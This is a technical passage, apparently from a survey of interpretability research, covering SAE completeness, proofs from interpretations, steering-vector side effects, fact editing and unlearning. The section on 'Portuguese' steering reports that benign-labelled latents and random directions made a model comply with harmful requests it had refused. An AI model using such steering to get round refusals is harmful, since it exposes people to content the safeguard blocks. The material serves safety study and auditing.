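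Hwang and colleagues prove when we can work out from data what would happen if a feature of a picture were different. For a classifier that uses labelled features, we can do this exactly when the classifier ignores every other feature that depends causally on the changed one. A classifier that used the smile and ignored the cheekbones would meet this condition. Ignoring features can reduce accuracy, so a classifier that lets us answer more of these questions may be less accurate. Classifiers that use raw pixels never meet the condition. The theorem is about changes to the person in the picture. If someone supplies an edited photograph instead, we can run the classifier on it.

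### How much current methods leave out

To find out how complete an SAE is, researchers replace a model's activations with the SAE's copies and measure how much worse the model gets. A common score is the *loss recovered*:

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{copy}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

L is the model's normal loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. L<sub>copy</sub> is its loss with the copies, and L<sub>0</sub> is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 3.0, 3.35 and 10, the score is 0.95. If average activations were used instead of zeros and gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would score 0.825. As with circuits, the result depends on the replacement value.

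A high score can also hide a large loss of ability. In 2024, when Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with copies made by an SAE with 16 million latents, its loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Wes Gurnee found in the same year that replacing an activation with its SAE copy changed a model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, which suggests that the part an SAE misses isn't just noise.

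*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) evaluates a *crosscoder*, a variant of the SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the loss recovered fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 latents, so a larger one might do better.

A list of active features also doesn't explain how they combine. In the model's second layer, the experimenters kept only the strongest feature at each neuron and removed the rest. This retained 10% of the loss recovered by the full copy when they used a standard crosscoder, and 63% when they used one trained to reduce interactions between features. The way we train the crosscoder therefore partly determines how much of a computation remains unexplained after we list the features.

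These scores are averages over ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead reworded sentences to see how many of the 20 most active latents stayed the same. In an SAE on GPT-2, about 11 of the 20 stayed the same when one word was replaced with a synonym, averaged over layers, and fewer than five did after a full paraphrase. In an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, about 17 stayed the same after a synonym replacement and about 14 after a paraphrase.

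Replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning, and the model may process the new sentence differently. Replacing one word changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. Some of the instability in the latents therefore comes from the model, and the instability alone doesn't show that the SAE is wrong. But an auditor who relies on the latents for one wording can't assume they will be the same for another.

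Ladner and Althoff also prove bounds on the copying error. They take a region around a sentence's activations at one layer and use a verification program to prove that no coordinate of the copy is off by more than δ anywhere in the region. Training one GPT-2 SAE to make δ small reduced the bound by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the list for only two or three of the top 20 latents. The program can't yet track a region through a whole model, so each guarantee applies to a single layer.

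For circuits, "complete" has a technical meaning. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it with their GPT-2 circuit for the task with John and Mary. Let F be the average margin, M the model and C the circuit. For every subset K of the circuit's components, they required

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

Removing a set of components K should affect the circuit about as much as it affects the whole model. This comparison can reveal missing backup components, because if the backups are outside the circuit, removing the main components will damage the circuit more than the model.

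"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that kept 87% of the model's margin. When a random subset K of these heads was removed from both the circuit and the model, their margins stayed close. But a search for difficult subsets found a gap of about 3.1 between them, compared with a full margin of about 3.6. The search was needed because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all.

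In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They replace the model's MLPs with more interpretable components and add *error nodes* to make up the difference between the original MLPs' outputs and the replacements'. The graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but nobody has explained the error nodes. Without these corrections, the team's largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The team said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

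### Turning an interpretation into a proof

All these scores come from samples. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an interpretation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over a whole set of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. If the explanation is poor, the bound is still valid but weak.

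Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Their proofs work roughly as follows:

1. **Interpret the network.** Its one attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, nor does a direct path from the last number to the output.
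2. **Reduce the cases.** The structure of the network guarantees that it is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.
3. **Assume the worst about the rest.** The proof gives any part that the interpretation doesn't explain the values that would do the most harm.
4. **Count.** The bound b is the fraction of inputs on which the network must still be right.

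More detailed interpretations gave shorter proofs but weaker bounds. These are averages over 151 networks:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretation: run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| The network's separate paths and the simpler sequences | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
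| The same, but without tracking which terms vary together | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

The first proof runs the model on every input. The second takes about four million times less computation, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. Because the first proof gives an exact answer without any understanding, a tight bound is evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short.

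A small example shows why the last two rows differ. Suppose the network is right when f + g is positive, and both terms depend on a number y that is either 1 or 2. When y is 1, f is 0 and g is 10. When y is 2, f is 10 and g is 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately gets only 0 + 0 = 0, which doesn't show that the network is right. A proof that accounts for both terms depending on the same y gets 10, which does.

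The method becomes harder to apply as networks grow, because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each contribute an error of 0.01 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 1. But unless the proof includes a reason why they cancel, it must allow for the worst case, which is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. They suggest that researchers might have to accept heuristic arguments about the typical case, which wouldn't provide the same kind of guarantee.

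They also had to devise each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how, in principle, a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. The proof would bound the error ε layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

K<sub>l</sub> is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and t<sub>l</sub> is the error that the crosscoder adds at that layer. If every K is 2, an error of 0.01 can grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. With current crosscoders, this approach gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for a full model.

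A compact proof about the four-number task covers every input, which no sample can do. But it doesn't cover interventions, and it doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since two rival explanations could both support good bounds.

### When finding the best circuit is hard

In "The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability" (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham prove that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for MLPs, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output. "Intractable" means that, under standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For many versions, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

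These worst-case results apply to methods that must work on every possible network, including ones that nobody would train. Trained networks may be easier. A smallest circuit always exists, because a network has finitely many circuits, and the results don't rule out that people could understand it.

Weaker goals can be easy to reach. Suppose the graph of GPT-2 small that Mahale used, which has 32,491 connections, gives the right answer on one prompt but the empty graph doesn't. If we delete the connections one at a time in a fixed order, some deletion must turn a right answer into a wrong one. A binary search finds such a deletion in about 15 tests. The circuit that remains just before that deletion gives the right answer and contains at least one connection it can't do without, though it may also contain thousands it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit of this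 relaxed kind is tractable.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a practical method, CircuitLasso, whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of model locations it covers. Estimating a useful circuit is a different problem from guaranteeing the smallest one, so this doesn't conflict with the hardness results. Those results mean we shouldn't expect a fast method that can certify, for any network, that no smaller circuit would work.

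### The case for a unique interpretation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They define a network's *ur-explanation* as the ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned, and argue that it is unique. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at every layer, over some distribution of data.

The "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories weren't approximately true. Some researchers apply it first to networks, arguing that networks predict so well that they must have captured something real, and then to explanations that successfully predict a network's activations.

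This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation isn't entirely wrong, but it doesn't show that the explanation is the only one. In the network with coloured shapes, the description in terms of attributes and the one in terms of objects both reproduce every activation exactly, so both are perfectly faithful by this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. They also leave open whether people could understand every important concept that a network uses, and call the view that we could the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*.

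Identifiability theorems offer stronger support. If U is the matrix that turns a model's last activation h into logits, then for any invertible matrix A,

$$Uh = (UA^{-1})(Ah)$$

A model with final activations h and output matrix U behaves identically to one with activations Ah and output matrix UA<sup>−1</sup>, for any invertible matrix A. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved in 2021 that, for a broad class of models and sufficiently varied data, two models with the same output probabilities have final representations that differ only by a linear transformation. Linear transformations include rotations, so the theorem doesn't determine which directions are the features.

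A further assumption can single out one set of features. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if data are a linear mixture of independent sources, and at most one source follows a bell curve, the data determine the sources except for their order and scale. In the network with coloured shapes, suppose colour c and shape s vary independently. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives, up to scale, c + s and c − s, which aren't independent because one is zero exactly when the other isn't. Assuming independence therefore selects colour and shape, whereas the SAE's sparsity penalty selected the four objects.

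If most red things in the data are square, colour and shape aren't independent, and the theorem no longer selects them. Similar theorems exist for sparse dictionaries, but they assume that every activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, much as the strong feature hypothesis does. Researchers still have to choose an assumption, but they can check some assumptions against data.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of *natural latents* tries to explain why different minds or networks should arrive at the same concepts. ("Latent" here means an unobserved variable, not an entry in an SAE's dictionary.) Suppose we split an article into two halves. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

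- Once we know Λ, neither half tells us anything more about the other.
- We can work out Λ from either half alone.

Any two natural latents Λ and Λ′ for the same halves must determine each other. Each half alone reveals Λ′. If we knew Λ and were still unsure about Λ′, we could learn something about the second half by reading the first, which the first condition rules out. So Λ determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of this result for conditions that hold only approximately.

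"The article is in French" meets the second condition but not the first, because the halves also share a topic and a style, so the language is not a natural latent of the two halves. It still follows from the argument that any variable that captures everything the halves share must determine the language. We therefore have reason to expect that a network good at predicting the second half from the first carries information about the language. This doesn't establish whether a single unit carries that information, and splitting the text differently may change which variables meet both conditions.

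The other evidence comes from small networks that researchers seem to have understood fully. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It represents the numbers as waves and combines them using trigonometric identities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this as an explanation that may be faithful at every step. But in 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues argued that earlier explanations of such networks left the MLP as a black box. They then showed that its neurons approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve.

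Networks trained on the multiplication tables of mathematical groups are a similar case. Two teams had published different explanations of these networks, but when Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs in 2024, neither gave a useful bound on accuracy. With a more detailed explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained on one group were at least 95% accurate. These cases show that researchers can fill gaps in an explanation, but can also miss large ones even in tiny networks.

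### What is impossible, costly and achievable

We can't guarantee a short, exact account of everything an arbitrary network does. If a network has memorized a million random yes/no answers, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible sets of answers, so an account that reproduces them all must in general contain about a million bits. We also can't use evidence to choose between descriptions that make the same predictions for every input and intervention. And we can't answer questions like the one about the smiling woman from the weights and observational data alone, because the answers depend on unknown facts about the world.

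Other kinds of completeness are possible, such as checking every input in a finite set, testing every subset of a circuit, or searching for the smallest circuit. But the computation required quickly becomes impractical for large models. Tight worst-case bounds on a whole language model may also fall into this category, but nobody has shown that short proofs of them exist.

What researchers can achieve is completeness for a declared scope. They need to specify a set of inputs X, a set of interventions I, a measure m and a tolerance ε. An interpretation E of a network N is then complete for that scope if

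$$|m(N_i(x)) - m(E_i(x))| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and } i \in I$$

where N<sub>i</sub>(x) is the network's result on x under intervention i, and E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the result that the interpretation predicts. I can include the option of leaving the network alone. The choice of m decides which alternatives count. For example, the margin between "Paris" and "Stockholm" doesn't test whether the interpretation can predict a preference for "Paris" over "Lyon".

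If X and I are finite, we can check the condition by running every combination. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on 11 questions, about 45,000 combinations for one model. For larger scopes we need a proof, and Gross and colleagues show that an interpretation can make the proof much shorter. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote, argues that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, which ε sets in the definition. With a large enough ε almost any interpretation is complete, so we learn little from a claim of completeness unless we know ε and which inputs and interventions the claim covers.

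## Steering and editing: where side effects come from

An engineer who steers or edits a model usually cares about behaviour that nobody has tested. If she steers the model towards French, she wants its arithmetic, politeness and refusals to stay the same, but few researchers would check all of these before labelling a unit "French". The side effects depend partly on the vector she adds, and the standard way to make that vector starts from a contrast.

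### A vector made from two sets of prompts

She writes one set of prompts, D<sub>+</sub>, that have the property she wants, and another, D<sub>−</sub>, that lack it. She runs the model on both sets and subtracts the average activations at one layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} h(p)$$

This *difference of means* is her steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common versions. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains that researchers without matched prompts often use the whole dataset as D<sub>−</sub>. The choice of D<sub>−</sub> therefore determines whether the vector means French rather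 than English or French rather than everything else.

The subtraction also picks up differences that nobody intended. Suppose an activation is a sum of property directions d<sub>k</sub>, each multiplied by the amount x<sub>k</sub> of that property in the text. Then

$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar{x}_k^{+} - \bar{x}_k^{-}\right) d_k$$

where the bars are averages over the two sets. Every property whose average differs between the sets contributes to v. If 90% of the French prompts mention food but only 10% of the English ones do, v is the French direction plus 0.8 times the food direction. Steering with it pushes the model towards food almost as hard as towards French.

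Real prompt sets differ in many ways at once. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task. One example pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), meant to capture formality, contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The two prompts also differ in medium and audience, so a vector made from such pairs might make the model write emails.

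*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the damage from one unwanted difference, the topic of the training examples. For ten concepts, it compared a training set that had a natural mix of topics with one of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, one averaging method's score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector from that set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic vector. Removing that direction using topic labels raised the score to 0.583. In this small experiment, the side effect came from the prompts, and someone who knew about the topics could remove it.

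The unwanted difference can also be the answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and makes most of its mistakes on one class. A vector from its failures to its successes then points largely from one answer to the other. Adding this vector can raise the score by making the model give a particular answer more often, without improving its reasoning.

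### Detecting a property and changing it

A direction that detects French well may be a bad direction for steering, even if the prompts are well matched. Suppose a layer's activation is

$$h = (x + s,\ s)$$

where x is 1 for French and −1 for English, and s measures how formal the text is and doesn't depend on the language. Subtracting the second number from the first gives x exactly, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). It uses the second number to cancel out the formality in the first.

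The difference of means is (2, 0), because s averages out. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of an English text gives the activation of an equally formal French text. If the engineer adds (1, −1) instead, the detector's reading also rises by 2, but the second number falls by 1 and the text becomes less formal.

Using the steering direction (1, 0) as a probe also fails. Projecting onto it gives x + s, which is 2 for a very formal English text (x = −1, s = 3) and −2 for a very informal French one (x = 1, s = −3). Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark described this difference between probing and steering directions in a 2023 study of how language models represent truth. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that steering along its direction will leave other properties unchanged.

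### How far a push spreads

We can estimate side effects with one line of algebra. Let v have length 1, let a be the steering strength, and let w be a *readout*, a direction along which some later part of the model reads the activation. After steering, the reading is

$$w \cdot (h + av) = w \cdot h + a\,(w \cdot v)$$

Every readout therefore shifts by a times its overlap with v. Only readouts exactly perpendicular to v stay where they were.

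Suppose the activation has d = 4,096 dimensions and the model has N = 100,000 other readouts, which point in random directions and have length 1. A typical overlap is 1/√d, or about 0.016. The largest is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}} \approx 0.075$$

With a = 10, the readouts shift as follows (the overlap of 0.5 is invented):

| Readout | Overlap with v | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| The direction v itself | 1 | 10 |
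| A related property, such as Spanish | 0.5 | 5 |
| The unluckiest of 100,000 random readouts | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| A typical random readout | 0.016 | 0.16 |

A shift of 0.75 hardly matters to a readout that normally varies by 5, but it could matter a lot to one that triggers a refusal whenever it passes 0.5.

This estimate treats most readouts as random, but training doesn't place them at random. If French and Spanish require similar processing, their directions may overlap far more than by chance, and this can cause a much larger side effect than any accidental overlap would.

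The estimate also treats the rest of the model as linear, but many models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next step uses it. If h has length 20 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 10, the sum has length 22.4, and the rescaling shrinks everything that was in h by about 11%, so even a readout perpendicular to v changes. Later layers also contain thresholds, so doubling the strength may have no effect on one behaviour and switch another on.

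### Sixty-seven behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects many others. The researchers made difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. The researchers steered with each of these vectors at five strengths that kept the text coherent. A language model then scored the text from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

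Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so accidental overlap explains very little of this. Most of the side effects come from structure the models have learned or from unwanted differences in the prompts.

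Engineers sometimes check a steering vector by computing its cosine similarity to the vectors for behaviours they want to protect. Ong and colleagues found that these similarities explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric and side effects aren't. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the behaviour pairs where both were significant.

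The estimate a(w·v) allows for this, because it combines the steering vector of one behaviour with the readout of the other. Ong and colleagues tested a version of it, using a linear probe r<sub>j</sub> as the readout for behaviour j and v<sub>i</sub> as the steering vector for behaviour i. They also tried a version with a matrix W, learned from ordinary text, that predicts how an activation changes between the steered layer and the probe's layer:

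$$\text{simple: } r_j \cdot v_i \qquad\qquad \text{with propagation: } r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

For new steering vectors, the rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.25 to 0.34 for the simple estimate and 0.35 to 0.39 for the version with W. Repeating the measurement on other prompts gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so both estimates miss a great deal. The version with W was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be strongest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

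### When "Portuguese" weakens refusals

Some side effects have no obvious connection to the feature's label. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models towards harmless concepts and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Without steering, the models refused all 100 requests in the test set. In one example, steering with a latent labelled "Portuguese" made Llama 3.1 8B reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused without steering.

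When steered with each of 1,000 SAE latents, the model complied 4.6% of the time on average, and 817 of the latents led it to comply with at least one request. Random directions also averaged 4.6%, but they were applied at a different layer, so the equal averages don't show that the two kinds of vector are equally risky. Under identical conditions on a single request, the latents led to compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions did.

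"Portuguese" was a good label for what the latent was supposed to do, and testing it against Spanish or Italian wouldn't have revealed the effect on refusals. But random directions also weakened refusals, and they have no labels to get wrong. At least part of the problem must therefore come from how refusals respond to being disturbed, rather than from misreading the latent.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that the harmful latents had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. They suggest that steering interferes with how the model arrives at a refusal, instead of simply pushing against the result. Ong and colleagues likewise found that similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict how much a vector would weaken refusals. An engineer who relied on that similarity to screen vectors would wrongly conclude that many were safe.

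These results don't necessarily contradict the tiny effect of random directions in Ong and colleagues' study, because the two teams measured different things, even on Qwen2.5-7B, which both tested. Korznikov and colleagues counted how often the model complied with harmful requests, which was 3.8% of the time with random directions. Ong and colleagues measured changes in average scores on mostly harmless prompts. An average score can stay almost constant while a few refusals turn into compliance, and even a few may matter. The damage is also easy to miss in a test of general ability, since the steering lowered Llama's score on a standard knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

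### Changing one fact

Editing raises the same question for permanent changes. A weight matrix turns an input k into an output, and an engineer who wants that output to change by r can add the matrix

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^{\top}}{k \cdot k}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta k' = r\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}$$

for any other input k′. Suppose she edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the input for the Louvre has 0.3 as the ratio on the right. The Louvre then gets 30% of the push towards Rome. ROME, the editing method from Meng and colleagues' 2022 study of factual recall, reduces this leakage by choosing the update that least disturbs a sample of inputs from Wikipedia. It protects the Louvre to the extent that the sample contains inputs like it.

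Meng and colleagues used their patching results to choose which layers to edit. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that such results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Patching identifies the activations that carry a fact on a given run, while editing requires finding weights that can be changed to make the model produce a different fact, and the two need not be in the same layer.

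Some changes to neighbouring facts are desirable. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also say that the tower is in Italy, but should still give its old height. Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of this called RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits. It checks, among other things, whether the model draws logical consequences, combines the new fact with others and preserves unrelated facts about the same subject. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change weights passed less than half of the ripple tests, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Whether a change to a neighbouring fact counts as a side effect or a success depends on which facts the test's designers thought should change.

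Such lists also leave out facts that nobody expected to be connected. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes ripple effects among facts about the same entity from those among apparently unrelated facts with similar internal representations. Tests organized by entity often miss the second kind, so CLaRE estimates the risk from how similar the two facts' representations are. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) makes the same criticism of predefined lists. It starts with facts that a model already gets right and checks which of them the model gets wrong after a different fact is updated.

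The evidence on general ability is more encouraging for small numbers of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked words. One of them, LLaDA, kept an average general-ability score between 76.2 and 77.2 in every condition reported. On the edits that could be compared directly, however, LLaDA's accuracy on logical consequences was only 0.33, and another model's was 0.50. These figures are very uncertain because they come from nine and eight edits, respectively. Long series of edits are riskier, since Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated edits first made models forget gradually and then damaged them abruptly.

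A stable general-ability score after an edit doesn't show that neighbouring facts are intact. If the edit corrupts 50 facts and the test samples 1,000 out of ten million, the test will probably contain none of the 50.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Interpretations can also make an intervention more precise than the data alone would allow. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifiers could not learn from the labels whether to use gender or profession.

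The team found the SAE latents that contributed to the classifier's accuracy and read each one's label and examples. They removed those they judged irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote female-associated words. This meant removing 55 of 67 latents for Pythia 70M and 43 of 46 for Gemma 2 2B. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentages for Pythia first and then for Gemma:

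| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy if its answers are read as gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9, 67.7 | 87.4, 81.9 | 24.4, 18.2 |
| After removing the latents | 88.5, 76.0 | 54.0, 51.5 | 76.0, 50.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1, 95.0 | 52.0, 52.4 | 89.0, 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0, 95.0 | 49.4, 50.6 | 91.9, 93.1 |

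The retraining used the original, unbalanced biographies and changed only the classifier's last step. The retrained classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data, and removing the same number of random latents had almost no effect. The labels predicted how the classifier would behave on male nurses and female professors, two groups absent from its training data. An interpretation can therefore be useful for cases unlike those that produced it.

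The edit succeeded on the balanced test, but that test measures only whether the model can still identify professions after gender is removed. The edit may have damaged other abilities, such as writing a biography with the right pronouns. An engineer who needs only the classifier can ignore that possibility, but one who wants to use the altered model for anything else would have to test that use separately.

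### Selective against what?

*Unlearning* aims to remove particular information from a model, such as facts about one person, and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) explains why ordinary SAEs are often bad at this. Training an SAE to reduce reconstruction error favours patterns that account for a lot of variance, and facts about one person account for very little. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left in the target data after those background directions were removed.

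Their method, SCALPEL, trains an SAE with an explicit contrast. It rewards the SAE for giving similar latents to different wordings of the same person's facts, and dissimilar latents to other text. It then scores each latent q by comparing its average strength on the target G with its average strength on the background:

$$s_q(G) = \frac{\mu_q(G)}{\mu_q(\text{background}) + \varepsilon}$$

Here μ is the average activation, adjusted for the length of the latent's direction, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. High-scoring latents are the ones to suppress. The best five latents scored an average of about 1.9 for an ordinary SAE and 24.5 for SCALPEL.

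Zehavi and colleagues tested this on three small models that they had taught the biographies of invented authors. SCALPEL removed information about the chosen authors with much less damage than an ordinary SAE, and was competitive with two strong methods that retrain the weights. SCALPEL suppresses the information while the model runs but doesn't erase it from the weights.

They also prove a bound on the side effects. If every suppressed latent scores at least s<sub>min</sub> and α is the strength of the suppression, the average change to background activations is at most

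$$\frac{\alpha}{s_{\min}} \sum_q \mu_q(G)$$

If one latent averages 10 on the target and scores at least 20, and α = 1, the bound on the average change across background texts is 0.5. A change of 0.5 on every background text would meet this bound, but so would a change of 50 on one text in a hundred and none on the others. Zehavi and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't cover the worst case or the model's behaviour.

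The score also depends on the background, which here consisted of other invented authors and Wikipedia text. Suppose the latent averages 0.5 on that mixture but 5 on novelists from the target's home town. Its score is then 20 against the mixture but only 2 against the novelists, although the latent and the model are the same. If the engineer wants to protect those novelists, she has to include enough of them in the background.

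The eight machine-learning researchers and engineers interviewed for *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) were aware of this kind of problem. They debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by turning SAE latents up or down. In one task, words written on an image misled the model, and in the other, the model assigned women to lower-status jobs. All eight corrected both errors, including some who hadn't worked out which latent was responsible. But they corrected them only on the few images in front of them, and they mentioned ripple effects and limited generalization as risks.

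### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer who wants a model to talk about a topic could also just ask it to. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning. A language model scored how well each reply expressed the target concept, whether it addressed the user's request and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The table gives changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, in English and averaged over four other languages:

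| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss in relevance, English | Loss in relevance, other languages | Loss in fluency, English | Loss in fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR, learned steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

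Difference-of-means steering did worst here. Its gain was small, and its losses were large in English and more than twice as large in other languages. An engineer who measured its side effects only in English would have badly underestimated them. Replies produced with A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompted replies did, but they were also more likely to be irrelevant.

A-PSR is a version of a method that Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe in *Steer Like the LLM*. They found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, a pattern that popular steering methods don't follow. They therefore trained a steering method to imitate prompts by adjusting its strength for each token. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that tests for side effects only by measuring fluency and whether the model follows instructions.

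Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's measures. But when they averaged eleven measures of side effects, including mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, every steering method that expressed concepts better than prompting also caused more side effects. The ranking changed because they tested more behaviours. The average gives all eleven measures equal weight, so an engineer who cared about only one might reasonably choose a different method.

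Steering still has the advantage of continuously adjustable strength. Weak steering improved some unrelated abilities, and reversing its direction removed or reversed the improvement. Side effects can therefore be beneficial, and weak steering isn't just noise. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) suggests another way to limit interference, by steering for only a few tokens, starting at the end of the prompt.

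Prompting did well in this comparison even though it requires no interpretation of the model's units. An engineer can limit side effects without knowing what a unit represents, as long as she can test for the side effects she cares about.

### Would a perfect reading remove them?

The argument from contrasts explains some side effects well. If the engineer deletes a unit labelled "French" that responds to every Romance language, she also damages the model's Spanish because her interpretation of the unit was incomplete. She could have discovered this by testing the unit on Spanish text. The argument also explains the side effects of a French vector made from prompts about food, since better-matched prompts would give her a different vector.

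Now suppose she correctly reads the unit as "a Romance language" and knows everything that later layers do with it. Deleting it will still harm the model's Spanish. She can predict the damage exactly, but the model uses the same unit for both languages, so she can't remove it for only one of them. This side effect doesn't depend on which contrast anyone chose.

A perfect reading might still help her find a better place to intervene. If the unit sends its signal to French and Spanish word endings through separate connections, she can cut the French one and leave the unit alone. Marks and colleagues found that the choice of where to intervene can matter a lot. They also tried removing the neurons that contributed most to gender, which they selected using balanced data. This worked much worse than removing latents, because those neurons also helped to identify the profession, while the latents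 separated gender from profession well enough.

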